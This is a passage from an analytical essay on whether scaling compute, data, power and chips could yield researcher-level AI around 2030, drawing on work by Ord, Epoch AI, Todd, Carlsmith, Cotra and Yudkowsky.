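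The millionfold figure overstates the problem because it includes loss from the unpredictability of the text, which no model can remove. Under the Chinchilla formula, no amount of compute could halve GPT-4's total loss, but 49 times the compute would halve the part that training can reduce. At 4.3-fold growth a year, that increase takes about two years and eight months. Ord observes that Chinchilla's curve is even less favorable than a power law, but the curve flattens because loss is approaching the minimum set by the text's unpredictability. Still, a 49-fold increase for each halving is expensive and can't continue for long once budgets stop growing.

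The more important reply is that small reductions in loss have accompanied large gains in ability. Going from GPT-2's compute to GPT-4's lowers the formula's total loss by only 14%, yet GPT-4 was far more capable, partly because of better algorithms. Ord accepts this and thinks progress has been impressive per year, though not per unit of compute. He also thinks a model's practical value may grow much faster than its technical scores.

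Some problems may also become solvable only above a threshold of compute. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that a single query costing $100,000 might solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not. Genewein and colleagues list several results of this kind that very expensive runs had produced by 2026, including a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. Such thresholds are a serious argument against inferring poor returns from a loss curve. They also make forecasting harder for people who expect high returns, because a smooth curve doesn't show where the next threshold lies.

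### Reinforcement learning and inference

All of this concerns pretraining. For the two newer uses of compute, reinforcement learning and inference, much of the public evidence comes from charts OpenAI released with its first reasoning models, o1 and o3. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), measured their slopes on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. A 100-fold increase in inference compute raised o1's accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. In the later chart, which covers both o1 and o3, a 10,000-fold increase raised accuracy from 26% to 88%, which fits this estimate.

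To compare these with pretraining, Ord uses earlier estimates that a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute matches about a 100-fold increase in training compute. A gain the size of a GPT generation would then take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. These estimates are uncertain. The Hex result that Aschenbrenner relied on puts the inference increase at about 250-fold, which implies a smaller but still enormous increase in reinforcement learning compute of roughly 60,000-fold.

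Companies made rapid progress anyway because they began with so little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning used 1% as much compute as pretraining for o1, a tenfold increase for o3 added only about 9% to the total. By July 2025, xAI reported using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining in its model Grok 4. Another tenfold increase from that level would multiply total training compute by 5.5. Ord expected one or two more jumps before this kind of scaling became too expensive.

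He also found that most of the benefit depends on longer answers. At the same answer length, Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 was only a little better than the model it probably came from. The larger gain came from its ability to use about 30 times as many tokens effectively, which adds to the cost of every run.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with much of this but considers the 10,000-fold figure weakly supported, because it rests on a few points from one company's charts and the slope depends on the training method. In one set of smaller experiments, a newer method had more than twice the slope of a common older one. Reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks that no amount of inference made possible before. The cost of a given ability also falls by very roughly five to ten times a year. OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens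 in April 2025 to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December, at a third of the cost. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small, cheap models.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours, on how performance changes with compute. Performance followed an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off at a ceiling. Many changes to the training method got a model to its ceiling sooner without raising it, but some methods had higher ceilings than others. Ord likewise interprets the straight lines in OpenAI's charts as the middle of an S-curve, and notes that inference gains sometimes level off below 80%. These ceilings count against the strict claim, because beyond a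 certain point more compute with the same method achieves very little. The broad claim can still hold if researchers keep finding methods with higher ceilings.

### The supply of text

Larger pretraining runs also need more text. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. The estimate excludes low-quality text and allows for some repetition. By the Chinchilla formula, a run of about 4 × 10^28 FLOP would need the whole stock, and the fastest compute trend reaches that size in early 2029. Developers often train smaller models on more tokens than the formula recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 38 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a run of about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP would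 need the whole stock, and the trend reaches that size in mid-2028.

Running out of new text doesn't stop progress at once, because a developer can still enlarge the model. With 300 trillion tokens, matching the loss of an ideal run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take only about 40% more compute. With 100 trillion, by the same formula, it would take on the order of a thousand times more. Epoch AI's range for the stock of text includes both figures, so the data shortage could be either a minor obstacle or a prohibitive one by the early 2030s.

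Developers can also train on the same text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) tested this with models of up to 9 billion parameters and training runs of up to 900 billion tokens. Up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text. Further passes helped less and less, until extra compute brought no improvement. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim et al., 2025) got more out of a dataset of 200 million tokens by discouraging memorization much more strongly than usual and combining several separately trained models. These methods matched the paper's baseline with about a fifth of the data. The result is promising, but the dataset was more than a million times smaller than the stock of public text.

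Patel's Skeptic thought nothing of this kind would be enough. He started from a direct-approach estimate that a model able to write a scientific paper would need 10^35 FLOP, and concluded that the world has 100,000 times too little data. Both numbers now look too pessimistic. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of that size would need about 2,000 times Epoch AI's estimate of the stock of human text, and the corrected constants with Epoch AI's median slowdown put the compute requirement far below 10^35 FLOP. But a 2,000-fold shortage would still make pretraining on human text alone unworkable, and the slowdown factor is too uncertain to rule out a shortage that large.

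The Believer's answer is synthetic data, which models produce themselves. If a model solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts, a developer can reward the successful attempt, and the success rate may rise to 10 in 100 and then 90. The Skeptic objects that nobody has shown that reinforcement learning can increase a model's underlying abilities. That objection was fair in 2023, but later reasoning models improved in roughly the way the Believer described. Genewein and colleagues think training on self-generated experience may get developers past a shortage of good data fairly smoothly.

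Patel himself gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would produce general AI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the Skeptic was right. The success of reinforcement learning since then favors the Believer, but that success has come mainly on problems where a program can check the answer. It may take years to find out whether a research question was worth asking, so developers have far fewer results to reward in training.

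## Engineering estimates of power, chips and training time

A larger training run needs chips, buildings to hold them, electricity, and months of uninterrupted computing. In August 2024 Epoch AI estimated how much of each would be available by 2030, and concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the target in the projections above, was probably feasible. The estimate covers only what engineers could build, not whether companies would pay for such a run or whether the resulting model could do research.

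### The estimate for 2030

The power calculation starts with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling bring that to about 1,700 watts, so the run needed about 27 megawatts (MW). A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 5,000 times as large, but three changes would keep its power needs from growing in proportion. Chips had been doing about 28% more operations per watt each year, which would make them four times as efficient by 2030. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but quicker to multiply, would double efficiency again. Training runs had also been getting 20% longer each year, and a run three times as long would need a third of the power to do the same work.

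power = 27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5,600 MW

Epoch AI rounds this to 6 gigawatts (GW). The United States can generate about 1,200 GW, so delivering 6 GW to one customer is harder than generating it. Even an aluminum smelter takes no more than about 1 GW. The table gives an 80% range for the largest training run that each limit would allow if it were the only limit.

| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
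|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across linked US data centers | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Communication delays | not applicable | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The range for linked data centers is wide because it depends on several guesses. US data centers of all kinds had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024. At 15% growth a year, they would reach about 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary internet and cloud services would use about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the company with the largest share had a third of that 30 GW and used 80% of its share for one training run, the run would get about 8 GW.

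A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs 16 to 20 million H100s, or their equivalent in newer chips, for about six months. Epoch AI assumed that one company could get about a fifth of the world's supply, so world supply would have to be around 100 million. Production capacity was scarce for advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and for high-bandwidth memory. Making the processors was less of a problem, because the two million H100s expected in 2024 would use only about 5% of the relevant capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them.

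According to the study, power would be the first constraint and chips the second, although power might be easier to expand. A gas plant can take less than two years to build, and by 2030 supplying the power for a cluster would cost about 40% as much as its chips. Getting power through the grid is slower because transmission lines take about ten years, new power plants wait about five years for a connection, and transformers can take two years to arrive.

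### What companies have built since

By 2025 the largest training runs drew 100 to 150 MW. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, projects 1 to 2 GW per run by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030. It uses the same method as before but expects run lengths to grow less. If each year compute grows 4.2-fold, hardware efficiency improves by 33 to 52%, and runs get only 10 to 20% longer, power has to grow 2.3- to 2.9-fold a year. Epoch AI puts the resulting range for 2030 at 4 to 16 GW and cautions that the upper end may not be achievable. The study also found it plausible that US AI data centers would have more than 50 GW in total by then. Applying the earlier shares to that total would give one run about 13 GW.

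Construction has kept up so far. In November 2026 the largest operating AI data center was the one Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 MW for computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2, built by xAI (now part of SpaceX), had about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, about 824 MW. Cooling adds 20 to 40%. The figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and about 80% of them should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

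Sites of this size are already large enough for the training runs projected for the end of 2027. Epoch AI expected Abilene to have the computing power of about a million H100s by November 2026. Running at 40% of capacity for 100 days, the site could perform 3.5 × 10^27 operations with 16-bit numbers or 6.9 × 10^27 with 8-bit numbers. The projected runs would need 3 to 6 × 10^27. For the end of 2028, Meta's Hyperion site could perform about 2.6 × 10^28 operations with 8-bit numbers, nearly the amount in the fastest projection, if Meta finishes it on time and uses all of it for one run.

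The 2030 run, at 2 × 10^29 operations, would take about 13 million H100-equivalents running for seven months with 8-bit numbers and 40% utilization. That is between three and four times Hyperion's computing capacity. If Epoch AI's figures for Hyperion's power and computing capacity are both right, its chips will need about 440 watts per H100-equivalent before cooling, compared with about 1,400 for the H100 itself. At that rate the run would draw about 5.9 GW, plus cooling. The 2024 estimate of 6 GW is therefore still close, and chips made after Hyperion's should reduce the power needed.

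No site on Epoch AI's list comes close to 6 GW. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2.263 GW in the second quarter of 2028. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which would imply about 3.6 GW by that quarter. The gap is weak evidence of slowing, because Epoch AI lists a site only after construction starts. The biggest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, so the largest site of late 2028 may not be on the list yet.

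A developer can also train one model at several sites. Google trained Gemini Ultra across multiple data centers, and EPRI reports successful synchronization between sites 15 to 50 miles apart. Linking three or four sites the size of Hyperion would be difficult to engineer but wouldn't require a new kind of power station.

Chip production is growing at about the rate the 2024 study assumed. The study projected that 30 to 100% more chips would be made each year and that each year's chips would be 44% faster, so new computing capacity would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. It has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped the equivalent of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI also found that packaging and memory, rather than the processors themselves, limited production in 2025, as the 2024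 study had predicted.

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, triple the total a year earlier. The 2030 run would need two-thirds as many. Even if the number added each year grew only 1.7-fold annually from now on, the world would have roughly 260 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029, and the run would use about 5% of them.

In the near term, the greater difficulty is that training needs the same chips as serving customers. OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data center capacity at the end of 2025, and Anthropic had 1.4 GW, according to an internal OpenAI memo. Some outside analysts expected each to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is about the power the 2030 run would need, but each company's capacity is spread over many sites and is not all used for training. In 2025 AI companies divided their power roughly equally between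 training, experiments and serving users. At that split, a company with 6 GW would have about 2 GW for training.

Growing demand makes it costly to move more capacity into training. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* described Anthropic's paying customers running into usage limits and outages because the company lacked servers. The price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first part of the year. By May, Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from its competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI notes that this was more than Anthropic had spent on all its compute in 2025.

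### Money and local opposition

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has put the cost of a gigawatt of AI capacity at up to $50 billion, according to The Information. Anthropic's recent deals support that figure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes $34.5 billion in loans for a little over 1 GW of TPU systems, and another $15.2 billion for five data centers totaling 1.43 GW. Adding the per-gigawatt amounts for the TPU systems and the data centers gives roughly $45 billion per gigawatt.

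A 6 GW cluster would therefore cost around $300 billion. A seven-month run would cost much less, because the cluster can do other work afterwards. If the equipment lasts five years, the run would use about 12% of its life, worth about $35 billion. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million for all of 2023. At the 2026 rate, a single run would cost nearly as much as the company spends on compute in a year. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, three times as much as the year before. At their current growth rates, both companies could afford the run by 2030.

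Whether those growth rates can continue depends on revenue and lenders. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's had passed $47 billion by May 2026, about five times its level the previous December. Anthropic is also a useful test of whether companies can borrow ahead of their revenue. It announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was still below $9 billion, and within months it and its partners had arranged nearly all the money.

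Suppliers made this possible by accepting part of the risk. Broadcom promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the TPU loans, up to a cap, and Google backed the rent on the data centers. Lenders charged 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt and 8.5% on another $4.5 billion that has no guarantee and is repaid last. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

That seems right for the next year or two, but the guarantees don't protect against a fall in demand for AI as a whole. In that case Anthropic would struggle to pay, the equipment would lose resale value, and Broadcom and Google would lose sales just when lenders called on their guarantees. The large technology companies also have less cash to spare. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their combined operating cash flow in the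 third quarter, after which they would have to fund further growth from reserves or outside investors. The Information, reporting on a discussion among data center executives, says capital is already the main bottleneck. It estimates that meeting demand by 2030 could cost nearly $7 trillion, but that figure covers the whole industry, and one company's largest training run needs only a small part of it.

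Local opposition can delay or move a site, but it would mainly affect training runs after 2028, because companies have already started building the sites they need for that year. In Pennsylvania, two utilities challenged Amazon's plan to take 960 MW directly from a nuclear plant, arguing that it would avoid the shared costs of the grid, and sought to limit it to 300 MW. xAI's first Memphis cluster drew 5% of the local utility's peak power, which helps explain why residents and regulators pay attention. A national restriction in the United States would be far more serious, since about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone there since 2022.

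At the end of 2026, the supply of working chips is the tightest limit on training, and companies also need those chips to serve paying customers. Power determines where and how soon companies can install chips, but it hasn't stopped the largest sites from growing. Money will probably become the tighter limit by about 2028 to 2030 because, as Epoch AI points out, investment can't keep more than doubling each year unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

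### How long a run can usefully last

A company short of chips could train for longer. A two-year run does eight times as many operations as a three-month run on the same hardware. But a long run has to start early, with older chips and methods, and a competitor who starts later can overtake it.

Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run*, published in 2022, turns this into a calculation. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants the best possible model by a fixed date. A run of T years has to begin T years before that date. If hardware and algorithms together improve exponentially at a rate g, whatever is available at the start is worse than what will be available at the end by a factor of exp(−gT). The effective compute of the run is therefore proportional to

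T × exp(−gT)

The first factor increases with the length of the run, and the second decreases the earlier the run starts. The derivative is exp(−gT) × (1 − gT), which is zero when T = 1/g. If each year a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation and algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined gain is 3.9-fold a year. Then g is ln(3.9), or 1.36, and the best length is 0.73 years, a little under nine months.

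| Length of run | Effective compute, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 100 days | 70% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.8 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 95% |
| 24 months | 49% |

Near the maximum, effective compute changes little with the length of the training run. Stopping after six months reduces effective compute by only 6% and brings the product out almost three months sooner, so a company with competitors has good reason to stop early.

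The 2022 study gives a range of answers, depending on what counts toward g. With hardware improvements alone, at a continuous rate of 0.281 a year, the best run lasts about three and a half years. Including better algorithms and growing budgets shortens it. *The Longest Training Run* gives a limit of less than three months for a developer who can't upgrade hardware during the run, and less than 1.2 years for one who can. Budgets matter because a developer who waits can afford more chips. If spending on training also grows 2.5-fold a year, the formula gives about five months. Epoch AI has since given this effect less weight, on the grounds that developers can add newly bought chips to a run already under way.

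Actual runs have been shorter than nine months, though they are getting longer. Llama 3.1 405B took 72 days, GPT-4 reportedly took about 100, and by 2025 many runs lasted more than 100 days. *The length of time spent training notable models is growing* (Emberson, 2024) documented the trend, and EPRI puts recent growth at 25 to 50% a year. If runs lasted 100 days in mid-2025 and kept growing at that rate, they would reach nine months between late 2027 and late 2029.

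Once training runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute has to come entirely from bigger or faster clusters. If compute has been growing 4.2-fold a year, partly because runs have been getting 25 to 50% longer each year, it would grow 2.8- to 3.4-fold a year without that lengthening. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* dates this slowdown to March 2029, with a 90% range from February 2028 to November 2030. It assumes that runs get longer until they last a full year, so the slowdown would come sooner if the best length is nine months or less.

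The nine-month limit applies to one uninterrupted run that keeps its original methods. A developer who continues training an existing model, improves the data partway through, or adds new reinforcement learning at the end still gets some use from the older compute. If only algorithms count toward g, because the developer keeps replacing the hardware, the best run length rises to about 11 months. But if AI researchers made algorithms improve tenfold a year, it would fall to less than five months, so the indirect claim, if true, would make very long runs less attractive.

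### Steps that cannot run in parallel

More chips can't shorten training indefinitely, because some of the work has to happen in order. Each training step updates the model's parameters once, using its errors on a batch of examples. Thousands of chips can divide a batch among them, but they can't start the next batch until the update is finished, because the next step uses the updated parameters.

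Larger batches reduce the number of training steps, up to a point. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of how best to change the model, and doubling the batch makes the estimate noticeably better. Beyond what is called the critical batch size, the estimate is already accurate enough that doubling the batch hardly improves it. A developer with twice as many chips can then process twice as many examples per step but still needs nearly as many steps.

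Each training step also has a minimum duration, because each layer of a network needs the output of the one before. Epoch AI counts eight successive multiplications of large tables of numbers per layer, four on the way forward through the network and four on the way back. When the chips share a server, each multiplication takes at least 13.7 microseconds, including the time to exchange results, so a layer takes at least 110 microseconds per step however many chips the developer has.

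Epoch AI assumes that the largest run that would fit into nine months has a batch of 60 million tokens, which people have speculated GPT-4 used, and a model with 700 trillion parameters trained on 14 quadrillion tokens. Training would take about 233 million steps of a tenth of a second each, which is enough time for about 840 layers at 120 microseconds per layer. The run would total 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Allowing for slower communication between chips in different servers reduces the maximum to about 7 × 10^30 FLOP, still 35 times the 2030 target.

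At 20 tokens per parameter, the 2030 training run would take about 14 million steps, which leaves 1.7 seconds for each. A signal can travel twice around a fiber loop connecting all the major US data center regions in about a tenth of a second, so distance between sites isn't a serious obstacle. Sequential delays are therefore unlikely to stop pretraining this decade.

Reinforcement learning could reach a speed limit much sooner, because each attempt at a task can take hours. A model writes one token after another, and a program can't score the attempt until it ends. At 100 tokens a second, an attempt of a million tokens takes almost three hours, so a nine-month run has time for only about 2,400 attempts in succession. If each attempt includes a week-long experiment, the run has time for at most 39.

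Developers have ways around this. They can run thousands of attempts at once, and large batches stay useful for longer because scores on hard tasks are noisy. They can also start new attempts before the model has finished learning from the old ones. Hardware is improving quickly for this kind of work. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for raw arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

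Even so, 39 rounds of learning is very few compared with millions of pretraining steps. A model could learn from its own month-long research projects only if it learned a great deal from each one, or if skills from shorter tasks carried over to longer ones. More chips would allow more projects to run at the same time, but wouldn't make any of them finish sooner. This is a problem for the strict claim in particular, and estimates of total FLOP don't account for it.

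### The argument from a slowdown around 2030

The writer Benjamin Todd argued in 2025 that, because of these limits, either AI will become good enough to speed up its own development by about 2030, or progress will slow and the chance of reaching that point in any later year will drop substantially. He considered the two outcomes about equally likely, though he said his estimate varied from 30 to 80%. He reasoned that AI improves because companies keep multiplying the compute and research staff they devote to it, and that neither can grow at recent rates much beyond 2030. The next increases would require trillions of dollars, a large part of US electricity, most of TSMC's advanced production and more talented researchers than exist.

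The evidence supports his premise that growth in compute will slow. Spending, the leading companies' share of the world's chips and the useful length of a training run are all nearing their limits. The predicted date of the slowdown could easily be wrong by a few years. If lenders lost confidence in 2027, the slowdown would come well before 2030, when much less of the expected growth had happened.

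Any slowdown in the growth of training compute would be gradual. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect an abrupt stop in 2029, because companies that hold their spending steady still add chips each year, and the chips keep getting better. If spending stayed constant and chips improved by 40% a year (between the longer-term rate of about 30% and the recent 49%), the compute used in the largest training run would also grow by 40% a year.

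The effect of the slowdown depends on how quickly algorithms improve. The table shows yearly progress in orders of magnitude of effective compute, assuming that physical compute grows 4.3-fold a year before the slowdown and 1.4-fold a year afterwards.

| Assumption about algorithms | Before the slowdown | After it |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement (strict claim) | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| Threefold a year throughout | 1.11 | 0.62 |
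| Threefold a year, then 1.5-fold | 1.11 | 0.32 |

If algorithms keep improving at the same rate, progress after the slowdown would be more than half as fast as before. The four years to the end of 2030 would add 4.4 orders of magnitude, and the following ten years would add 6.2. Someone who spread their probability for the unknown requirement evenly over orders of magnitude, as Aschenbrenner recommends, would then give the 2030s a higher total probability than the rest of this decade, but a lower probability per year. If algorithmic progress also slows, the 2030s would add 3.2 orders of magnitude, which would strengthen Todd's conclusion.

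Todd expects algorithmic progress to slow because new ideas become harder to find and researchers need more compute to test them. He estimates that if compute and algorithmic efficiency grew by 50% a year instead of tripling, a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of two and a half. His estimate is about right if 50% is the combined rate. If each grows by 50%, effective compute grows 2.25-fold a year and the leap takes about seven years. Slower growth in compute wouldn't immediately leave researchers with less than they have today, so their experiments wouldn't suddenly stop.

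"By 2030 or probably much later" is therefore too stark a choice for the broad claim, under which researcher-level AI could quite easily arrive in the early or middle 2030s. It fits the strict claim much better, because with methods fixed, progress depends on compute. A tenfold increase in compute takes about 19 months at the recent rate but nearly seven years at the slower one, so if compute alone has not produced researcher-level AI by around 2030, it could take much longer.

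## Comparison with the human brain and the charge of inefficient algorithms

A person can become an AI researcher by about age 30 with a brain that runs on roughly 20 watts. The largest training run projected for 2030 would draw about 6 gigawatts, enough to power 300 million brains. Some of that difference comes from hardware, because the brain uses less energy per operation than a chip. Critics of scaling compare the number of operations to find out whether the algorithms are inefficient too.

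### How much computation a brain does

Most of this debate relies on an estimate from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report that the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to perform tasks as well as a human brain.

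The method Carlsmith trusts most is to count the signals between neurons. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections through which one neuron affects another. On average, a synapse passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, and he allows 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal.

low estimate = 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s

high estimate = 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s

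He also tried scaling up from parts of the brain that artificial systems can already imitate. Estimates based on the visual cortex gave weak evidence that this range isn't much too low, while some models of the retina suggested higher figures. He based an upper limit on the brain's energy supply and Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

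Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP/s a person has used about 10^24 FLOP by age 30. The table compares this with GPT-6 Astra, which Our World in Data lists at 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and with a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the target for 2030.

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Total by age 30 (FLOP) | Astra's training compared with this | 2 × 10^29 run compared with this |
|---|---|---|---|
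| 10^13 | 10^22 | 94,000 times | 20 million times |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 940 times | 200,000 times |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 9.4 times | 2,000 times |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | about 1/1,100 | 1/5 |

Astra used more computation than the human total across Carlsmith's main range, and less only in the bottom row, which he considers unlikely. The estimate for Astra is also uncertain. If it were 31 times too high, the largest error Our World in Data allows for, Astra would still have used 30 times the central human figure, but only about a third of the high one.

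By the central estimate, GPT-3 used a third of a human lifetime's computation in 2020. GPT-4 used 20 lifetimes' worth in 2023 but was nowhere near able to do a researcher's job.

### The argument and two conclusions from it

The charge of inefficiency has three steps:

1. People become researchers on about 10^24 FLOP.
2. The forecasts expect researcher-level AI to need hundreds to hundreds of thousands of times as much.
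3. Therefore a far more economical way of learning exists, and today's algorithms waste most of their compute.

Some critics conclude that scaling is the wrong route to researcher-level AI, which would probably put it further off than the trend suggests. Others conclude that a better algorithm could produce it on existing hardware. It could then arrive at any time, even before the big data centers of 2030, because shortages of power and chips would not hold it back. People often treat these conclusions as the same, but they have opposite effects on a forecast.

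*[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang*, a forum post from 2021, claims that today's neural networks learn so inefficiently from data that no amount of scaling will let them beat people in every domain. It also claims that the brain's learning algorithm would fit into a handful of scientific papers and, once published, would be running at scale on ordinary chips within ten years. The author deliberately left out the technical reasoning and, when readers asked how sure they should be, answered "at least 10%". One reader gave the claim about neural networks a 95% chance of being right, but put the chance that the brain's algorithm would soon run at scale at much less than 5%.

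According to Epoch AI, xAI's Colossus 2 has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. Using 40% of that capacity, it could perform 10^24 operations, the central figure, in 28 minutes. It would need less than two days for 10^26 operations and 53 years for 10^30. A much smaller group with 1,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about 29 days, for roughly $2 million at $3 per chip-hour.

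A brain-like system would also need a lot of memory. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Jacob Cannell, an independent writer on AI and neuroscience, calculates that a single 2021 graphics chip could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. A developer would need about 1,000 chips to store the network, which is a tiny cluster by current standards, and those chips could run about 1,000 copies of it at once.

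A harder problem is whether 30 years of learning can fit into a month. Suppose ten copies of a child's mind each spend an hour on a different activity, such as reading a book about trucks or building a sandcastle. A developer would want to merge what they learned into one mind. Today's neural networks learn in roughly this way, by averaging updates from thousands of examples processed at the same time. Nobody knows whether a brain-like algorithm could learn this way, and some learning has to happen in order because later ideas depend on earlier ones. But a slow algorithm would delay researcher-level AI by the length of the training run, which is a much smaller obstacle than having no algorithm.

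So the premises do support the conclusion about existing hardware, provided that engineers can find such an algorithm and run it on chips, but they don't establish when anyone will find it. If someone did so in 2028 and trained a researcher-level system on 10^24 FLOP, Aschenbrenner's date would be about right but his explanation would be wrong. Cheap hardware would still have helped, because many groups can now afford a training run that uses as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, and more attempts should improve the odds that one works.

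### Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors

Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had long before tried to predict when human-level AI would arrive by estimating when hardware would match the brain's computing power. Carlsmith points out that this approach leaves out the software and, in machine learning, the computation needed for training. Training the image classifier ResNet-152 took about a billion times as much computation as using it to classify one picture.

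Ajeya Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, tried to fill this gap in a draft report in 2020. She estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI by comparing it with several biological quantities, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | Basis for the training requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation by one brain from birth to adulthood, adjusted for less efficient machines | 5% |
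| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | Computation by all animal nervous systems since they first appeared | 10% |

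She left the remaining 10% for the possibility that none of these would be enough.

The three neural-network anchors received most of the weight. They start with a network that does about as much computation per second as a brain, then use scaling laws to estimate how many training examples it would need. The horizon is how long the network acts before it learns how well it did. If the number of examples stays the same, lengthening the horizon from a second to an hour multiplies the compute by 3,600. Forecasts based on predicting the next word are therefore much more optimistic than forecasts based on learning from whole research projects.

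Cotra based the lifetime anchor on the same 10^24 FLOP, then multiplied it by a factor centered on 1,000 because neural networks need so much data and human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. The result is about 10^27 FLOP, which Astra has now nearly reached. The evolution anchor is about 10^41 FLOP. If training compute grows 4.3-fold a year, going from 10^27 to 10^41 FLOP would take about 22 years, so the choice of anchor largely determines the date. Cotra's median date was around 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022.

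She put little weight on the lifetime anchor partly because it seemed too cheap. In 2019, 10^24 FLOP cost only about $10 million, so if that were enough, someone should already have succeeded. This is good evidence that 10^24 FLOP isn't enough with the methods people had tried, but much weaker evidence that it wouldn't be enough with an algorithm nobody has discovered.

In December 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected Cotra's use of the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need. He argued that brains and AIs use resources in different ways, so knowing how much one uses is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. The brain runs on 20 watts, for example, but nobody would predict that human-level AI would arrive once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He also thought the computing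 power required would depend on methods that Cotra could not foresee, since past progress had come from new kinds of algorithm as well as steady improvement in old ones.

His objection is a strong reason not to use the anchors to pick a likely year. It weakens the three-step argument less, because that argument needs only one working example of an efficient learner. It is also a reason not to treat 10^24 FLOP as a natural target, since a different working algorithm might need far less computation than a brain, or far more.

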